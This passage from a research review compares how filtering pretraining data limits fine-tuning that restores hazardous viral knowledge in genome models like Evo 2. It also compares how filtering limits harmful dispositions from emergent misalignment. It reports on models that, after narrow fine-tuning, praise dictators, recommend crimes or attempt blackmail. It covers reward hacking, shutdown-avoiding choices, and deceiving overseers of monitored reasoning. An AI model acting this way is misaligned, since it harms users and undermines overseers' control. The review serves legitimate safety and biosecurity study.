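| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

Before fine-tuning, the model did little better than guessing, so the exclusion had worked by this measure. Fine-tuning greatly improved its predictions for the viruses it had trained on. Measured by loss, only about an eighth of that improvement carried over to unseen viruses, and training on bacteriophages alone produced about a third of that eighth. With only 12 unseen viruses, the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model reads at once, which may have damaged the model and made these results an underestimate.

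They then tested whether the model could tell which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. None of its training data included that virus. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random escape mutation above a random mutation of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5. The version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, and the other two did no better than guessing. Some knowledge had therefore transferred to an unseen virus, but a purpose-built tool scored 0.8, so someone interested in this task would have no reason to use Evo 2.

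*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined how far such transfer reaches. Its framework, BioRiskEval, tests how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence (how much harm a virus does). After less than one GPU-hour of fine-tuning on all but one species in a genus (a group of closely related species), Evo 2's perplexity on the missing species fell to the level of harmless DNA from its pretraining data.

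Transfer to a missing genus was much weaker. In one family of viruses, perplexity fell by about 20% but stayed above the harmless level, and in another it did not fall significantly even after 2,000 training steps. A fine-tuner can therefore leave out a few species without losing much, but needs data on a fairly close relative of the virus of interest.

In the other two tests, the model's predictions correlated modestly with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Wei and colleagues obtained the predictions either from the probabilities the model gives to sequences or from a linear probe of its internal activity. For comparison, they probed Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no training on genome sequences.

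| Prediction | Evo 2 as released | After fine-tuning | Llama, by probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, from probabilities | 0.03 | 0.16 | – |
| Effects of mutations, by probe | 0.16 | little change | about 0.10 |
| Virulence of influenza in mice, by probe | 0.46 | about 0.48 | about 0.26 |

The improvement in the first row took 28.9 GPU-hours and brought Evo 2 close to ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. But a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings, so even the unfiltered model predicted little of what this test measures.

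The probes found about as much information in the released model as fine-tuning brought out. Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably learned something relevant to viruses despite the exclusion. This is plausible, because viruses depend on the cells they infect and the model was trained on the genomes of many hosts. However, the results call for caution because Llama, which was not trained on genomes, reached more than half of Evo 2's correlation in both probe tests. The probes must therefore have learned part of the pattern from the examples used to fit them. The virulence test also covers only one kind of virus.

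No one has trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 on unfiltered data, so these studies can't establish how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored. Neither group tested generation, so the studies also don't show whether fine-tuning lets the model write working human viruses. Black and colleagues warn that average perplexity could be misleading, because a model with poor perplexity that occasionally produces a viable and unfamiliar design might be more dangerous than one with good perplexity that only imitates known viruses. The coverage profile also distinguishes average loss from the chance of a rare success.

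### The developers' position

Arc Institute maintains that the exclusion worked as intended. In its tests, leaving out the viruses weakened the model's predictions for human viruses, and attempts to make it write pathogenic viral proteins gave "effectively random" results. These findings describe the released model, which the fine-tuning studies also found to be weak before fine-tuning. Arc Institute adds that future models will need further safety work as they become more capable.

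Jaspreet Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, who co-wrote the Black study, had also worked on Evo 2, and Evo 2's first author helped with the fine-tuning. According to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, Evo 2's developers have publicly acknowledged that fine-tuning can partly recover the excluded abilities.

Nobody involved calls the fine-tuned model a serious threat at present. Wei and colleagues write that its capabilities remain limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes". Righetti and colleagues note that other public models already do better on some of the relevant tasks, and they are more concerned about how little expertise the fine-tuning now takes. One of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to reproduce much of the Black result over a weekend for about $760, though the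 improvement on unseen viruses again fell short of statistical significance.

### What separates the two cases

| | gpt-oss | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of pretraining | Hazardous text, mainly on biology | Viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| Related data that stayed | Ordinary biology, part of it at half volume | Bacteriophages and the genomes of many hosts |
| Where the missing data are | Spread over papers and websites | Public genome collections |
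| Did testers put the data back? | No | Yes, in part |
| Measure of success | Expert-level questions and tasks | Prediction of sequences and their effects |

For a fine-tuner, the biggest difference between Evo 2 and gpt-oss is how easily the withheld data can be found. Genomes come as separate records labelled by organism, so a developer can exclude a whole group almost completely, and someone else can find the same group again. Text on a hazardous subject has no such labels, so OpenAI's filter probably missed some of it, and a fine-tuner who wanted the text it removed would have to recognise it among millions of ordinary documents.

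The two sets of tests also measured different things. Perplexity on viral genomes is similar to loss on medical papers, which a filtered language model can bring back down without learning much medicine. In Wei and colleagues' virulence experiment, perplexity fell sharply within 100 steps while the virulence predictions hardly changed. Evo 2's rapid recovery on related species is therefore good evidence that it had learned the sequence patterns of those genomes, but much weaker evidence that it had learned how they function. The biology tests for gpt-oss come closer to measuring practical ability, although most of them also use harmless tasks as proxies for dangerous ones.

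OpenAI could also interpret its results by comparing the fine-tuned model with one it had already judged to be below the High level. Genome models have no comparable threshold, and nobody knows what correlation with laboratory measurements would make one dangerous. Black and colleagues call for tests sensitive enough to rule harms out with confidence, because ordinary attempts to break a safeguard can only confirm that a harm is possible. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary, adds that evaluators should allow for what a model could gain from further data. Some of that data may belong to companies or states and be impossible for outsiders to assess.

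### Controlling access to the data

A developer's filter doesn't affect what data a fine-tuner adds later, so several proposals from 2026 would restrict who can obtain the most hazardous biological data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort pathogen data into five tiers by how much the data are likely to contribute to dangerous abilities in a model trained on them. Higher tiers would have stricter controls. For the most worrying new datasets, researchers would have to prove their identity and get approval for their intended use.

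A companion proposal, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), applies tiers to the models themselves. The Initiative is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security. Its framework recommends that developers match access to the risk of each tool, and that funders offer them cheap or free computing to host their models. Hosting lets a developer offer a model without publishing its weights. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the two proposals as complementary. Restricting data can slow down someone who already has a model's weights, and restricting access to the model can stop someone who already has the data.

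Pannu argues for the data controls in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), saying that legitimate researchers should have access to dangerous data but that nobody should post them where anyone can download them anonymously. She also points out that developers have no expert guidance on which data are dangerous, so some guess and voluntarily exclude viral data. A shared classification of dangerous data would help even with models whose weights stay private.

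Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The protein structures it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to collect. They argue that as computing gets cheaper and coding agents take over the engineering, data may be the main remaining obstacle to building a dangerous model. They are unsure how far this holds, because a small dataset might be enough for a narrow task and agents may be able to assemble new datasets from results scattered across publications.

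The clearest limitation of the controls is that they cannot recall data already in circulation, including the public genomes that Evo 2's developers left out. They could do more for data from future experiments that measure the effects of changes to a virus. Fine-tuning on genomes alone recovered little of this knowledge, so new measurements could help a fine-tuner much more than additional sequences.

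Restrictions also burden the people who use the data to protect the public. Black and colleagues note that weaker models of viruses may slow vaccine design, a delay that matters most in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a writer at the University of Virginia, raises the same concern. An exemption for outbreaks would help, but somebody would have to decide quickly when it applied, and data released in an emergency would stay public afterwards.

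It is also unclear how much data the controls would have to cover. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, favours managed access to the very large datasets that future models will need, but leaves open whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that restricting individual species would be too narrow, since a model can learn about a restricted species from its close relatives. Restricting a whole genus would leave a bigger gap in the model's knowledge, at least for models like Evo 2, but it would also require approval for far more ordinary research.

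## Harmful dispositions compared with missing knowledge

Some harmful objectives, such as insulting users, lying to them or recommending a crime, need little knowledge. They depend more on a disposition, which is a tendency to behave that way. Filtering pretraining data slowed the relearning of biothreat facts, but it has done much less to stop fine-tuning from giving a model a harmful disposition.

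### Models pretrained without toxic text

O'Brien and colleagues, who built the biothreat filter, also provide the closest comparison. They tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Maini and colleagues. One was an ordinary baseline, and the other was trained on a corpus without text that a filter had flagged as toxic or harmful. Both were later trained to follow instructions.

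O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested it on 250 other harmful requests. GPT-4o graded whether the model tried to comply and how well it succeeded. On average, the filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant than the baseline. They were much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains examples of compliance. Circuit breaking helped, although fine-tuning had quickly undone it in the biology tests.

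O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of the corpus, but not against behaviour that requires only a certain style of response. The two experiments differ in model size, filter and grading, so they don't establish that this explains the different results. The attack also used 3,900 examples. Ten had been enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so a test this large could miss a filter that delayed compliance by a few dozen examples, though such a short delay would hardly inconvenience an attacker.

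### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Fine-tuning can also produce dispositions that the training examples never show. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

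According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it did not appear after training on secure code. It also largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about the intentions of whoever wrote it.

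The effect varies between models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Turner and colleagues that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code has this effect only on versions specialised for programming. Bad advice affects a wider range of models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four general models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. The models then gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of unrelated questions, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers in the same fields.

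The original contrast between the two code datasets disappeared when Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on them. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the model trained on the educational version. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment, but that differences in the length of the training responses explained most of the apparent effect. Narrow training does cause broad misconduct, but how often it occurs and how easily it can be reversed depend on superficial features of the data.

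### Whether pretrained personas explain it

One explanation is that the model learned the harmful character during pretraining. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, as described in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), training the Assistant to write insecure code is evidence that the Assistant is malicious or sarcastic, and the model then behaves accordingly in all contexts.

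Researchers have found internal activity that fits this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to pretraining documents quoting morally questionable characters. Strengthening the feature makes the model misaligned, and weakening it reduces the misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening just one of them in Gemma 3 27B raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning.

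Nadaf found a small set of directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But blocking them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the directions may represent more than a persona. The model had also already been through instruction training, so the directions didn't necessarily come from pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that pretraining matters, because the activations of base models also predicted how aligned the answers to different questions would be after narrow fine-tuning.

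Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of text these features might come from. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. The highest-ranked included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. (They used a public corpus as a stand-in, because the developers haven't published the models' own training data.)

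Fine-tuning on the highest-ranked documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. The lightly edited documents produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in the run that reached 4.6%, another 32% were incoherent. Training Gemma 3 on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same documents as inspiration made 10.4% of its answers misaligned with little incoherence, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. They can't yet say whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing caused the increase over the edited documents.

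Pretrained personas therefore explain a good part of the effect, but probably not all of it. Anthropic is unsure how complete this explanation is, and asks whether later training also gives models goals that don't belong to any simulated character.

### A mixture model of a harmful disposition

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), by Wolf and colleagues, provides a simple way to reason about such personas. It treats a model as a mixture of a harmful component and a well-behaved one:

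$$\pi(y \mid x) = \alpha\,\pi_{\text{harmful}}(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{good}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the harmful component. Wolf and colleagues prove, within their framework, that if a model shows a behaviour with any probability above zero, some prompt can trigger it, and that longer prompts can make it more likely. Each harmful line in the prompt is evidence that the harmful component is the one writing.

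The same arithmetic gives a rough picture of fine-tuning. If each training example is $r$ times as likely under the harmful component as under the good one, then after $n$ examples the odds in favour of the harmful component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, r^n$$

If the starting weight is 0.001 and each example triples the odds, seven examples multiply the odds by 2,187. This raises them to about 2.19 to 1, a weight of about 69%.

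This model is a simplification. Gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule, training examples provide overlapping evidence, and a network doesn't contain a list of separate characters. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples and still got misaligned answers only some of the time. The simplified model is useful for showing how the amount of fine-tuning needed changes with the weight.

| Weight of the harmful component | Average draws to see it once | Examples to pass 50%, each tripling the odds | Examples to pass 50%, each adding 10% to the odds |
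|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 | 73 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 13 | 145 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 19 | 218 |
| Zero | never | never | never |

If a filter makes the harmful component a million times rarer, finding it by sampling takes a million times longer, but the number of examples in the third column rises by only 12. That would explain why toxicity filtering offered so little protection against fine-tuning.

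Reducing $r$ helps more, because it makes every example weaker evidence. The security-course framing may work this way, since a well-behaved teacher might also write flawed code for a class. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related result from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found emergent misalignment in models that learned reward hacking (earning reward by cheating on a task). Training on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character eliminated the misalignment.

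This protects developers from misalignment they didn't intend, but a hostile fine-tuner can pick examples that no well-behaved character would write, which keeps $r$ high. Even for developers, common repairs can leave misalignment that appears only when the context contains certain cues. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this for three repairs: mixing in benign data, training on benign data afterwards, and adding a prompt that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable.

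### What a weight of zero would require

In the formula, a weight of zero stays at zero however many examples the fine-tuner supplies. To get a weight of zero by filtering, a developer would have to remove every text that could teach a model what malice looks like, including crime reports, history, court records and most novels. In Vetter and colleagues' ranking, the villain features drew on a few topics, but the features for sarcasm and mockery drew on many. For some of these, no topic made up more than a tenth of the top documents, so a filter that works by subject would have no main topic to remove.

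Even a perfect filter would leave in the knowledge and concepts from which a model can learn a harmful disposition. A model that can give safe medical advice knows which drugs people shouldn't combine, and if it understands negation and opposites, it can recommend combining them. A harmful adviser can use the same knowledge as an ordinary one for a different aim, and stories about ordinary rivalry or revenge are enough to teach a model that people sometimes want to hurt each other. For a similar reason, leaving plot twists out of the pretraining data delayed the small story-writing models in learning to write them but didn't prevent it. Fine-tuning can build a component that is treated as absent in the mixture model.

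Filters that judge text by its content can also miss a disposition. In Anthropic's experiments on subliminal learning, a model with some trait generates number sequences, code or worked mathematics, and a filter removes every explicit reference to the trait. A copy of the original model trained on the filtered output still picks up the trait, whether it is misalignment or a fondness for an animal. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar problem in supervised fine-tuning data. Dropping certain prompts did not stop a model from attempting blackmail in a contrived test, but having a different model answer those prompts did. Both results concern fine-tuning data written by models. They could matter for pretraining as machine-written text becomes more common on the web, though subliminal learning has mainly appeared between models with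 the same starting weights.

In the mixture model, reweighting the components can bring out a harmful disposition but doesn't supply missing facts. Even if fine-tuning gives the harmful component all the weight, a model that hasn't learned the relevant biology will comply with a harmful request but answer it incorrectly.

### Toxic text as an aid to control

If a developer can't remove a disposition by filtering, the attempt may have drawbacks without much benefit. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models pretrained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at recognising toxicity.

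Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic text could make a model easier to control later. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the corpus. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifted the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxic text. The table compares the clean model with the one that had 10% toxic data, on a benchmark where a higher score means more toxic output.

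| Method of control | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and dispreferred responses | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with toxic data started out worse but ended up better under every method. Li and colleagues attribute this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity. When a concept is rare in training, a network tends to store it in directions it also uses for other things, so suppressing the concept disrupts those other things more. In their toy experiment, adding examples of a rare pattern reduced its overlap with the others. Beyond 10% toxic data, the benefit of steering shrank.

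The gains are uneven. Supervised fine-tuning improved only slightly, and strong steering noticeably damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering cut the success rate of automated adversarial prompts to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the other, but with 200 prompts that gap could be due to chance. More importantly for misuse, Li and colleagues tested whether the developer could control the model, but not whether that control would survive hostile fine-tuning. A clear direction for toxicity could help both developers and attackers, because anyone with the weights can steer towards it as easily as away from it.

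A model can learn about harm from non-toxic text as well as from toxic text. *Safety Pretraining* also rewrites harmful text, for instance as a conversation in which a parent explains a sensitive topic to a child. This keeps the ideas but changes their context, which should teach the model the concept of harm with fewer examples of people enjoying it.

### Adding texts about well-behaved AI

A developer can add good examples to the pretraining data instead of removing bad ones. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Alignment Pretraining*, using 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design as those in *Deep Ignorance*. For their filtered model, they removed 9.3% of pretraining documents, including most discussion of AI and stories about evil machines. For two others, they left the corpus unfiltered and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a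 high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly.

In each test question, the models chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The team had written synthetic documents about the situations in only the first of the two sets of questions.

| Base model | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
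| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and much of the effect persisted through later training. After the same supervised and preference training, and with a prompt calling the model helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The model with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one at this stage, which fits Li and colleagues' finding. Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions left all the models' rates about the same. The changes to the pretraining data lowered average performance on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

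Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned each time, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on the financial advice, the model whose earlier training data included extra examples of good behaviour recommended "absolute censorship" to a would-be ruler of the world. The extra documents did not make bad behaviour hard to learn, though they had made good behaviour the default, which protects users against a model's own tendencies and against careless but benign fine-tuning.

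In the tests, models chose between two written options, and a model that picks the better one may act differently when it has tools and a long task. The team also did not use reinforcement learning, and advice data that was less harmful might have revealed differences between the models.

### Whether a disposition takes fewer bits than expertise

A natural explanation for this is that specifying a disposition takes much less information than specifying expertise. In the mixture model, picking out a component with a weight of 1 in 1,000 takes $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits. Now suppose a task depends on 1,000 unrelated facts, and the model gives each correct answer a probability of 1 in 100. Supplying all the facts takes about 6,600 bits, and examples about one fact provide no information about the others.

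Tice and colleagues' models allow a rough test of this explanation, because they share their design and much of their training with the biothreat models. Each team removed between 8% and 10% of pretraining documents. The biothreat filter still had a measurable effect after long fine-tuning on hazardous papers, while the filter for AI discussion gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad advice. The explanation predicts this difference, but the AI filter left in text about human villains, so it didn't remove the disposition in the way the biothreat filter removed the facts.

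Emergent misalignment usually takes thousands of examples, which fits the 10-bit count less well because a single paragraph can hold far more information than that. The count is only the minimum information the fine-tuner must supply, and it doesn't measure how efficiently gradient descent uses that information. Vetter and colleagues' documents show that text with the right content can fail to change the model's disposition at all.

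Fine-tuning can also bring out knowledge with few bits if the model already has it, as the quick return of unlearned facts showed. The number of bits needed therefore depends on whether the model already represents the disposition or knowledge. Models usually do represent dispositions, because people write about motives in all kinds of text, whereas a specialised laboratory method may appear in only a few papers.

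Some harmful conduct requires both a harmful disposition and specific knowledge. A model needs very little training to become willing to deceive, but deceiving a competent overseer for weeks takes planning and knowledge of how the oversight works. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering pretraining data may still be worthwhile in such cases, for example to remove detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning.
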